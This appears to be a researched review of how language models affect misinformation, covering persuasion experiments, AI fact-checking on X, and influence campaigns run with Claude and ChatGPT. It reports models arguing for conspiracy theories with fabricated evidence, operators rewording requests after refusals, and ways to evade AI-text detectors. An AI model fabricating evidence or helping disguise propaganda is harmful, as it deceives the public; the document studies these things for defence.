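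Participants in these two experiments also rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and more informative, possibly because they included claims the participants had never heard, some of them made up. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments and excluded conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions, participants rated the debunking model higher, so the ratings are poor evidence for either side.

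### After the truth came out

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. A new instance of GPT-4o, given the full transcript and the original instructions, rebutted the false claims.

One participant was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the idea with fabricated evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction. Average belief followed a similar pattern, with smaller changes. In the first experiment, it fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below.

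These new beliefs were easy to reverse, but the researchers corrected them under near-ideal conditions. The correction came within minutes, answered every false claim individually, and reached people who had just learned that they had probably been misled. Victims of a real campaign seldom get a correction with any of these advantages. Participants also gave their final rating straight after the correction, so nobody knows how they would have answered a month later.

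### An instruction to be accurate

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left its debunking about as effective as before. Its success fell partly because, in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model made little attempt to do so and often argued against the theory while presenting the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but had only 64% of the effect of the unrestricted GPT-4o.

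Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model's failure to comply, but judging by their figures, weaker arguments seem to account for slightly more than half of it. The cause matters because a producer could discard the conversations in which the model failed to comply, but could not easily make true evidence for a false theory more convincing.

The comparison between the second and third experiments is less secure than the comparisons within them. The researchers recruited the two samples separately, and participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average, although age did not reliably affect how much people's views changed. The researchers also did not preregister the third experiment, meaning they did not publicly commit to its analysis in advance.

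The instruction did not eliminate the effect, because a model can mislead with true statements. It can pick out the suggestive facts about an event, leave out the context and place unrelated facts side by side. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, where a fact-checker would find little to correct, Costello and colleagues found that the model still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second.

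A producer would leave the instruction out, so it protects people only if the developer builds something like it into the model. GPT-5.2 shows that developers can do this. Although it was told to promote the theory, it tried to in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others. The other three new models complied between 88% and 97% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 complied most often, even though the Claude models were the most reluctant to write posts for state propaganda in Quelle and colleagues' test in July 2026, so a model's caution with one kind of request is evidently a poor guide to its caution with another.

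### Believing and sharing

Before and after the conversation in the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory and estimated how likely they would be to share it.

After debunking, the share of participants who would probably publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2 points. Promoting the theory had much less effect. The share who would publish a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, neither quite statistically significant, and hardly changed with Gemini. With GPT-5.2, that share fell by 20.8 points. When conversations in which a model did not follow its instructions were excluded, debunking had about three times as much effect on posts as promotion did.

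People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect, since sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. This is the best evidence in the experiments that accuracy has an advantage. It is relevant to campaigns that depend on real people to spread their stories, but it is weaker evidence about those that use their own fake accounts. The posts were also hypothetical. Costello and colleagues cite earlier work in which stated intentions to share predicted real behaviour reasonably well, but they could not ethically check this by asking people to publish conspiracy theories.

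People who trusted AI more shifted further, both toward false beliefs and away from them, while frequent users of AI shifted less. Politics and religion made no reliable difference.

### Why conversations persuade

In the largest study of persuasion by chatbots, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, such as housing and immigration. They measured the effect as the percentage-point difference in average agreement between people a model had tried to persuade and a control group.

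A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. The debunking effect was more durable and had hardly faded after two months. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why, though people may later encounter more counterarguments to an opinion on housing policy than to a belief about the moon landing.

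The researchers told the models to use one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Supplying a lot of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, despite widespread concern about personalised propaganda.

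Models that made more claims also got a larger share of them wrong. When an early 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. Such a model would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with study averages of 5.6 claims and 16%. That amounts to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

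But the inaccurate claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. That seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which restricting GPT-4o to the truth made it much less effective. The likely explanation is that being free to lie helps most when promoting something false. Both sides of an argument about immigration can find plenty of true facts, whereas someone arguing that the moon landing was faked soon runs out.

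Producers don't need the largest models to persuade people, either. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, at least as high as that of a standard version of GPT-4o from 2024. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found newer models more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

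### Nobody pays people to listen online

All these participants had agreed to take part and were paid. Those in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could leave after two exchanges without losing any money, but stayed for seven on average. This shows that people can find such a conversation interesting once they are in it, but not that they would start one while scrolling through a feed. The researchers also doubt that many people would keep up demanding political discussions outside a survey.

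If a debunking chatbot lowers its users' belief in a conspiracy theory by 12 points, but only 1% of the people who have seen the theory talk to it, average belief in the whole group falls by 0.12 points. A chatbot that promotes the theory would be limited in the same way, but its operators can also show written messages to people who never asked for them. Going by the British results, a written message has about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Operators can also start conversations by replying to strangers from fake accounts. Fact-checkers can do the same openly, although people may be less receptive to a stranger who tells them they are wrong than to one who agrees with them.

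Corrections shown next to a false post avoid much of this problem, so their effectiveness in practice matters more than how well a chatbot argues in a survey.

### Fact-checks that made things worse

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed people political headlines, some with a language model's fact-check. They measured discernment, which is how much more people believe true headlines than false ones. The model identified 90% of the false headlines as false, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve discernment or the accuracy of what people said they would share. Fact-checks by humans improved both.

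The model's fact-checks did harm in two situations. When it mislabelled a true headline as false, people believed the headline less. When its verdict on a false headline was "unsure", people believed the headline more, perhaps because they took the lack of a clear "false" as mild support. A fact-checker that abstains when its evidence is weak avoids wrong verdicts but may still mislead readers. The label "no reliable source has confirmed this" might work better than "unsure", though DeVerna and colleagues' results do not settle that.

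The model dates from 2023, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. The experiment still shows that counting the falsehoods a fact-checker catches is not enough to judge it, because mistakes about true headlines can cancel out the benefit.

### "Is this true?"

Since March 2025, users of X have been able to tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, under any post and get a public reply. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a similar account. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to the two accounts between February and September 2025. Their paper, *@Grok Is This True?*, is the largest study of automated fact-checking in everyday use.

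On a set of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the humans agreed with one another 64% of the time. The chatbots were therefore less reliable than a second human opinion, but the gap was smaller than their agreement rates alone suggest. On posts that both chatbots had rated, one called the claim true and the other called it false 13.6% of the time, so a user unhappy with one chatbot's verdict has a reasonable chance of getting a different one from the other.

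The versions of Grok available through its API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the version replying on X did, and not significantly less often than the human fact-checkers agreed with each other. So the public account's weakness came partly from how the company had set it up. Fact-checking breaking news is even harder. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes users turning to the chatbot while recycled war footage and AI-generated videos of strikes were spreading widely.

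X users usually ask Grok to check claims in the way that chatbots handle best. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined requests to Grok and found that the wording is almost always a bare "is this true?". That is a neutral question, and in NewsGuard's tests, chatbots repeated far fewer falsehoods in response to neutral questions than to leading ones.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and his co-authors found that fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. This is a better result than DeVerna and colleagues got with an older model. But participants' reactions depended on their party when they knew that a verdict came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

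When someone asks Grok about a post on X, few other people see the answer. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, analysed 169,137 exchanges in many languages from Grok's first three months on X. Only 17.8% were requests to verify something, and 76.8% of users called on Grok just once. Grok's replies came quickly but typically reached small audiences, while the original post kept circulating without them.

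### Notes written by models

Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to posts, shows them publicly. Volunteers write short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post only if raters who have usually disagreed agree that it is helpful. Since September 2025, X has also let outside developers submit notes written by AI, which carry a label and go through the same rating.

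Li and Bakker (2026) built one of these AI writers for *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. It searched the web and X, decided whether there was enough evidence for a note, and wrote one if there was. Between November 2025 and January 2026 it published 1,614 notes. Other users had written 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 people rated notes from the AI writer, the other users, or both.

| | Model's notes | Human notes |
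|---|---|---|
| Shown under the post | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rated unhelpful overall | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |

The model's notes appeared less often than human notes, but they were also usually written later. Although the model can write far faster than a person, X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, whereas a human could write a note immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Late notes collect fewer ratings, and X's formula pulls the score of a note with few ratings towards zero.

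To allow for this, Li and Bakker compared individual ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Politically neutral and left-leaning raters both scored the model's notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. Right-leaning raters scored the two about equally, with the model's notes ahead by only about 0.01. Raters tended to describe the model's notes as more neutral in language and better sourced. When the researchers used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes still scored higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, but were not significantly more likely to reach the threshold for display.

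Li and Bakker's comparison measures helpfulness rather than accuracy, so it relies on the raters to notice errors. The model did best on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where a checker often has nothing to look up.

AI writers now supply a substantial share of the Community Notes that people see. Indicator, an online publication, put their share at 11% of helpful notes in December 2025 and about 18% in early January. By September 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credited them with an 86% increase in notes shown. If human output had held steady, they would have been writing about 46% of those notes. Most of their successful notes were on posts for which no human had proposed one, so they mainly added coverage.

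Volunteers may not keep contributing at the same rate, however. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected the trend from before Grok's launch and compared it with the following three months. Requests for notes, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Other changes at X could have contributed, but users who can get an answer from Grok in seconds have less reason to wait for volunteers to write and rate a note. Bobek and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that the two systems complement each other because they overlapped little and Grok's replies did not predict later notes. If volunteers do leave, it will also be harder to get model-written notes displayed, since only human ratings can do that.

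### Who gets a correction

People ask Grok or Perplexity whether a post is true only if they suspect that it might not be. Those most in need of a correction never wonder, so the chatbots will reach them only if they come across another user's question. Suspicion also depends partly on party. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to query posts by Republicans, so Democrats were often checking a post by an opponent. Both chatbots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often.

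Strong conviction makes people harder to correct, but the bigger difficulty is getting them to listen. In the 2024 debunking study, the effect was smaller for people who considered their theory very important to their view of the world, though it did not disappear.

Notes on X reach some of the people who did not ask for a correction. About 13% of the notes by Li and Bakker's model appeared. If half of a post's views come before its note appears, only about 6.5% of the views of posts for which the model wrote notes would include the correction. Better writing could slightly raise the share of notes that appear. Earlier access to posts, which X controls, might raise both that share and the share of views that include the correction.

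Platforms make most of the decisions that determine how effective a correction is, and they can reverse them. DFRLab reported that by June 2025 Meta was rolling back its earlier content moderation, which relied on staff and paid partners, in favour of community notes, which rely on volunteers agreeing across political lines. X decides who may write notes, how many favourable ratings a note needs and how Grok answers the public. Fact-checkers depend on platforms more than people spreading false stories do, because placing a correction beside a story requires the platform's active cooperation, while spreading the story requires only an account that stays open.

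## Influence campaigns that used language models, and how they were found

Much of the work in an influence operation is keeping fake accounts open and getting real people to look at their posts. Anthropic and OpenAI have described how operators used Claude and ChatGPT for such work, and readers can use these reports to compare what the models produced with how far it spread.

### The Breakout Scale

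Both companies rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published with the Brookings Institution in 2020. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* explains that the scale is based on how many platforms a campaign reaches, whether it breaks into mainstream media, and whether it provokes a policy response or a call to violence. The table lists examples that the two companies have rated.

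| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Batches of 50 posts praising Kenya's energy minister |
| Two | Several platforms, but no real audience beyond the operation's own accounts | The French agency's network of fake news sites |
| Three | Several platforms, with some signs of a real audience | The International Burke Institute |
| Four | Established media, such as radio stations and news sites | Russian propaganda on a Central African radio station |
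| Five | A public response from a prominent figure | A Russian hoax in Peruvian schools |
| Six | A policy response or a call to violence | None of the cases discussed here |

One episode can decide a campaign's rating, so a campaign with thousands of ignored posts could reach Category Five if a politician took up a single story. Investigators also need evidence before they raise a rating, which makes it closer to a minimum than to an estimate. For example, Anthropic placed an operation it linked to United Arab Emirates officials in Category Three because it could not confirm broad public attention or any effect on policy.

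A difference of one category means little, because neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi man's invented news stories in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. It put a Malaysian operation that also used several platforms in Category Two.

The scale is least useful for operations that don't need a large audience. Anthropic describes one that it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved. They also used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic rated the operation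 Category Two. But in experiments, conversations with a model persuade people more than written messages do, so a few dozen conversations could matter more than thousands of posts that nobody reads. *Towards A New Toolkit* proposes a different framework that would count such conversations and the ties an operation builds inside a community.

### Seven campaigns compared

The next table covers three campaigns from Anthropic's September report and four that OpenAI exposed between June and October 2026. The last two rows, "Bogus Bylines" and "Dark Clark", come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

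| Campaign | Who ran it | What the model did | Known output | Category | How investigators found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Probably a private Chinese company working for provincial governments | Wrote comments, images, login code and work reports | Comments and images on X | Probably Two | Prompts and documents in ChatGPT |
| French news network | An advertising agency | Wrote articles and slanted real ones | 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Two | Claude account, shared hosting, near-identical articles |
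| Malaysian election platform | An Istanbul technology company | Built software to run fake accounts, rewrote news, wrote false dossiers | About 1,000 fake accounts and a news site | Two | Anthropic's monitoring of Claude |
| International Burke Institute | Operators in Russia | Wrote promotional posts and replies | Posts on five platforms | Low Three | An inquiry into AI-written posts |
| Central African radio | A Russian-speaking coordinator in Bangui | Wrote scripts, briefings and staff contracts | Daily broadcasts | Four | A tip from outside researchers |
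| "Bogus Bylines" | Apparently a commercial operator in Iran | Polished articles, wrote pitches and comments | Almost 100 published articles | Four | ChatGPT accounts, traced to published bylines |
| "Dark Clark" | Operators in Russia | Wrote reports to superiors, some forgeries and scripts | More than 60 articles, fake audio, a hoax in schools | Five | The operators' own reports in ChatGPT |

The Category Two rating for Data Center Bandwagon is an inference. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives an explicit rating only for a second Chinese campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", which it places in Category One. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: ‘Likely’ Chinese influence operation* gives ratings of 1 and 2 for the pair, which leaves the 2 for Data Center Bandwagon.

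In these cases, publishing more did not bring a larger audience. The French agency published about 90 articles for every one that Bogus Bylines placed, yet ranks two categories lower. Seven hand-picked campaigns can't establish a general rule, but they raise the question of where the successful ones found their audiences.

### Where the audiences came from

The Central African operation had a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, which the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded in 2017, according to an investigation that Anthropic cites. The coordinator also got material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for journalists in return for airtime. Claude turned the coordinator's talking points into scripts and posts. It also drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored employees' articles and recommended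 whom to keep. This saved the coordinator a great deal of office work, but the station and the national broadcaster already had listeners.

Much the same is true of four accounts that supplied Russian state media such as Sputnik and RT. Their users used Claude as a sub-editor for outlets that already had audiences. Anthropic could match only some of the output to published items, which ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that was broadcast.

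Dark Clark relied even less on a model for its content. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that its main front, the Social Research Center, posed as a Latin American think tank led by an invented person called Mia Clark. The operators hired local researchers, who wrote most of the center's material and apparently did not know they worked for Russians. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to report to their superiors, and that AI-made fakes were a minority of the work.

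Dark Clark earned its Category Five rating for a hoax that began with emails to schools. The operators posed as an education authority in Peru and asked the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that at least one school held such an event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. The operators used ChatGPT to translate and edit material, which may have improved their Spanish. But the hoax worked because a school trusted an official-looking request and many Poles already had strong feelings about Bandera.

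The model's contribution is clearer in some of Dark Clark's forgeries. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied. The operators were in Russia and mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, so they may have lacked the knowledge of Bolivia needed to write such a script themselves.

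Bogus Bylines is the best evidence that a model can help an operation reach people. Its operators invented seven journalists and used their names to pitch long articles about the war between the United States and Iran to small and medium-sized outlets. About a dozen outlets, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers, published or syndicated the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the writing seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought an Iranian operation like this would have struggled much more a few years ago.

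Publication is still weak evidence that many people read the articles. They often drew few comments or reactions, and not all of a Facebook page's followers read the articles it links to. Some articles also didn't have to get past an editor, since one persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without prior review. *Middle East Monitor*, by contrast, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors.

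The same operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes or replies. This comparison is better than one between separate campaigns because the operators and the model were the same and mainly the route to readers differed. OpenAI found the same pattern in the Russian operators' reports, where campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that used fake accounts. The pattern also fits an earlier Chinese operation, which OpenAI rated Category Four because it got long articles into Latin American media, perhaps by paying. Its social media posts attracted very little engagement.

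Nimmo, now principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators with volume and translation but did not solve their main problem, distribution. In 2025, OpenAI again said that better tools had not generally brought operations more engagement. Some of the use it found that year had little to do with reaching audiences. For example, Chinese propagandists were also using ChatGPT to write performance reviews for their bosses, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

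The cases from 2026 mostly support that remark, though Bogus Bylines is a partial exception. OpenAI said the Russian and Iranian operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

Operators have also begun to use models to build tools for distributing propaganda. The company behind the Malaysian platform used Claude to write software for running its fake accounts, including a warm-up period in which each account behaved normally before posting propaganda. The platform combined census and electoral data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies so that posts could exploit local tensions over race, religion and royalty. Its dashboard let users set how many artificial views a target should receive, and someone requested a million for the prime minister's account. Artificial views may impress a client or push a post up a feed, but software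 generates them, so they don't show that any voter saw the post.

Operators have reasons to exaggerate, so their own figures are unreliable. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed millions of views and likes for one official, but the platform was for sale and Anthropic could not verify the numbers. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, writes that some of Dark Clark's reports claimed credit for events the operators had nothing to do with. OpenAI did confirm that the news articles about the Peruvian schools existed.

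Refusals hindered several campaigns but did not stop them. The Central African coordinator asked Claude to name real people as militants, wanting security forces to act against them. Claude refused, so the coordinator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. When Claude refused parts of the Malaysian project, the user proposed milder wording and kept building.

### Seeing the prompts

OpenAI's access to the prompts was crucial in Data Center Bandwagon. Fake accounts posted comments complaining that data centres were raising electricity bills, a common opinion in the United States, beside links to genuine news stories. A fact-checker would have found little to correct. An AI-text detector might have flagged some comments, but they were short, and many honest people also use models to write. The prompts, however, showed that someone writing in Simplified Chinese had asked ChatGPT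 for comments that appeared to come from Americans of various backgrounds.

Asking a language model to disguise the origin of a post can help the post pass as human, but it can also give the company that runs the model another reason to investigate. The people promoting the International Burke Institute told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. The Central African coordinator told Claude to drop the formatting habits that make text look machine-written.

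Many operators also told the models who they were. Iranian users reached Claude through VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then named their institutions and roles in conversation. The Data Center Bandwagon team had ChatGPT edit reports on how to keep Facebook from noticing that its accounts were coordinated. Dark Clark's operators discussed wages, hiring and dismissals, which persuaded OpenAI that they controlled the Social Research Center rather than just working for it or observing it. Linvill thought they had used AI as a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that this helped get them caught.

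Even light use of a model can expose a much larger operation. The Burke Institute investigation started with AI-generated social media posts, which led to the institute's website, its "sovereignty index" and about a dozen Telegram channels, several with 10,000 to 20,000 followers. None of the articles on the website came from ChatGPT. Most of those OpenAI sampled were copies, and others looked like machine translations from a Slavic language. One called Germany's "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. An AI-text detector that examined only the website would probably have missed its connection to the posts.

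### Shared servers, timing and tips

Investigators can also use evidence that doesn't depend on prompts, such as domain registrations, hosting and account details. The French agency's sites looked like independent local newsrooms, but the agency had registered their domains from France within ten weeks and hosted them all behind a single deployment. It had created most of the fake commenting accounts in June and July 2025, and many of them had AI-generated profile photos.

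The sites' timing also revealed that they were coordinated. On 11 September 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for different regions. If unrelated sites each published one article at a random time that day, the chance of all the articles appearing within three minutes of each other would be about 0.4% for two sites and about one in ten billion for five. Real newsrooms don't publish at random, and a news agency's story can appear on dozens of sites almost at once, but those sites usually credit the agency and have real reporters.

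An operation can't hide a shared server by improving its writing. This kind of evidence also accumulates across accounts, as it does when a detector judges many posts instead of one, but it doesn't depend on machine text differing from human text. It can therefore expose operations that copy articles or employ people to write them.

Starting from a known fake account also reduces false alarms, because fake accounts are much more common among accounts that promote the same obscure websites than on a platform as a whole. But someone has to find the first account.

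Anthropic found some campaigns through outside tips. It learned of the Central African operation from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project that also confirmed who was involved. Anthropic found the Kenyan campaign after OpenAI passed on a tip about people who kept returning to ChatGPT. The Kenyan user asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts that looked spontaneous, and used the same template to advertise shops.

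Defenders use models too. OpenAI says its investigators use AI agents and its programming tool Codex to spot suspicious patterns and support research using public sources. It hasn't published figures on how much time this saves, or how that compares with the time campaign operators save.

Operators can learn from each exposure. The Bangladeshi man rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and the Malaysian platform regularly renewed its accounts' cookies and internet addresses. An operator could also easily give each fake news site a separate host and publish its articles hours apart, though this would take money and effort. The operator would have to be equally careful with every site, because a single mistake may be enough for an investigator.

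Banning an operator from a model does not shut down the rest of the operation. CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* found that the Burke Institute's website was still publishing after OpenAI's report and still listed UNICEF as a partner, although UNICEF had denied the partnership.

### When no company can see the prompts

When an operator runs an open-weight model locally, the developer receives no prompts and has no account to ban. This would have mattered more in some of the seven campaigns than in others.

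The French network would still have been vulnerable to detection, because its hosting and publication times were visible from outside. Outside researchers had already identified the people behind the Central African operation. Dark Clark would have been much harder to piece together. Fact-checkers and governments had caught some of its falsehoods as they appeared. In March, for example, Lupa Media debunked a video claiming that Ecuador was recruiting its citizens to fight for Ukraine. But nobody could tell from a fact-check of a video in Ecuador that the same people were emailing schools in Peru or employing researchers under a false name. The operators' reports to their superiors connected these activities, and OpenAI could read those reports only because the operators had used ChatGPT to write them.

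Journalists can sometimes find similar records without an AI company's help. Lautman describes an investigation in which All Eyes on Wagner found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions paid for by Politology, a Russian organisation that grew out of Wagner's influence work. A downloaded model would not have produced subscription invoices, though leaked emails or an employee could still reveal its use.

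Some operators seem to have this in mind. OpenAI says that China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. Yet the people behind both Chinese campaigns in its June report used ChatGPT to criticise American technology, and OpenAI could not determine why they chose it. Habit and convenience are plausible reasons, but neither guarantees that operators will keep using ChatGPT.

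### Which campaigns become public

The public record contains the campaigns that companies caught and chose to report. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse. It sees only what people do with Claude, so once an operation's content is live, it depends on public sources and other companies' data to track it.

Even a large number of published cases would be weak evidence of which models operators prefer. Suppose half of all campaigns use commercial services and half use open-weight models, and investigators catch 60% of the first group and 5% of the second. About 92% of exposed campaigns would then have used commercial services.

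The effect on reach is harder to predict. Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases, and only the Central African one was above Category Three. Some of the others may have had small audiences because Anthropic stopped them early. Successful operations could also be missing from the record because they avoided the big companies' services. But a campaign that provokes news stories and official denials gives investigators more to find, and companies have a reason to publish a striking case. The low ratings are good evidence that many operators failed to find an audience, but they don't show what share of all operators failed.

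Companies also have interests in what they report. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI is not a neutral party in a report about propaganda against data centres, because it has raised money to build them. The other campaign in that report was connected to accounts that spread false stories about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI did not claim that foreign propaganda had created the opposition to data centres, and Nimmo said that the debate already existed. Nimmo also invented the scale OpenAI uses to rate its cases, which probably makes the ratings more consistent but means that nobody independent has checked them.

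Outsiders can verify parts of these reports. Journalists found the invented authors' pages at *Middle East Monitor*, which has since removed them, and the Peruvian and Polish articles are public. Because the prompts are not public, outsiders must rely almost entirely on the company for claims about what operators asked a model to do.

### Counts by fact-checkers

Fact-checkers provide a measure that doesn't depend on AI companies. EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) counts the articles that 35 fact-checking organisations in the European Union and Norway published in September 2026. Of the 1,525 articles, 235 (15%) concerned content created or altered with AI. The share fell in August and returned to its June level in September, so it did not rise steadily over the summer. Full Fact's share is higher, at 24%, but it includes suspected AI content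 and covers a different period, and the organisations may differ in how they choose what to check.

These percentages measure what fact-checkers examined rather than what people saw. EDMO also lists the five false stories that circulated most widely in Europe that month. One was AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet, and another, about Ukrainians being forced into the army, was partly AI-generated. The other three were misleading content that EDMO does not attribute to AI, including a story about immigrant women queuing for free childcare in Amsterdam.

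The count is also a poor guide to influence operations. EDMO thinks people probably shared some of the AI content, including the flood videos, to make money. Nearly all its examples are images and videos, in which viewers can sometimes spot flaws. Fact-checkers would count a false article that a model wrote for a fake news site only if they realised a model had written it. Most of the campaigns in the table took steps to prevent that or used people to write the text.

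## Arguments about which side gains more

Researchers who agree about what the exposed campaigns achieved can still disagree about which side gains more from language models, because they differ on what most limits misinformation. If the main limit is the work of writing posts and running accounts, models help producers a great deal. If the main limit is readers' attention, making posts easier to write changes little. If the main limit is the difficulty of staying hidden, defenders may gain more, because they can use models to search for hidden campaigns.

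### Lying first

A producer can invent a claim in seconds, but a fact-checker needs evidence to refute it. The producer also chooses the subject and timing, and can test drafts before publishing. For example, a public AI-text detector might catch 95% of disguised articles. A producer who generates 50 versions of an article would then have a 92% chance that at least one passes, if each version passes or fails independently. The real chance is probably lower, because versions generated by the same model share writing patterns.

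Producers can test their posts against a detector only if they can see its verdicts. A platform can keep its detector private and remove accounts in batches weeks later, so that producers can't tell which posts were detected. They can still test on commercial detectors, and a method that evades several of those may also evade a private one.

A more ambitious argument concerns AI agents, models that can operate software and carry out tasks on their own. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues (2025) warn of "swarms" of such agents. The agents in a swarm keep lasting identities and memories, vary their wording while pursuing a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

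The main danger they describe is false consensus. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others seem to think, and a crowd's judgement is informative only if its members judge independently. If 100 people each have an independent 60% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. If one operator replaces 30 of them with accounts that all give the wrong answer, the correct answer will win a majority only about 2% of the time, even though the other 70 people are as well informed as before.

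Honest groups could run swarms too, but Schroeder and colleagues doubt that this would restore the balance. Social media often rewards outrage, fear and group loyalty, which suits manipulators. Honest groups also can't pretend to be hundreds of independent citizens without deceiving people.

Much of this is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues call the harms conditional. The nearest real cases appear in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, in which Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported for *The New York Times* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of agents, with little human involvement, to open fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and fill them with false posts. Frenkel and colleagues call the campaigns crude. A month later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) still found no clear evidence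 of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Agents that open accounts and post quickly have some of a swarm's features, but they are far from winning a community's trust over months.

Simulations can't settle how people would respond. In *IO Factory*, Schroeder (2026) ran simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and recorded changes in the simulated users' beliefs, but rules in the software determined those changes. The simulation is more useful for testing detectors, since it records which agents coordinated and who saw their posts.

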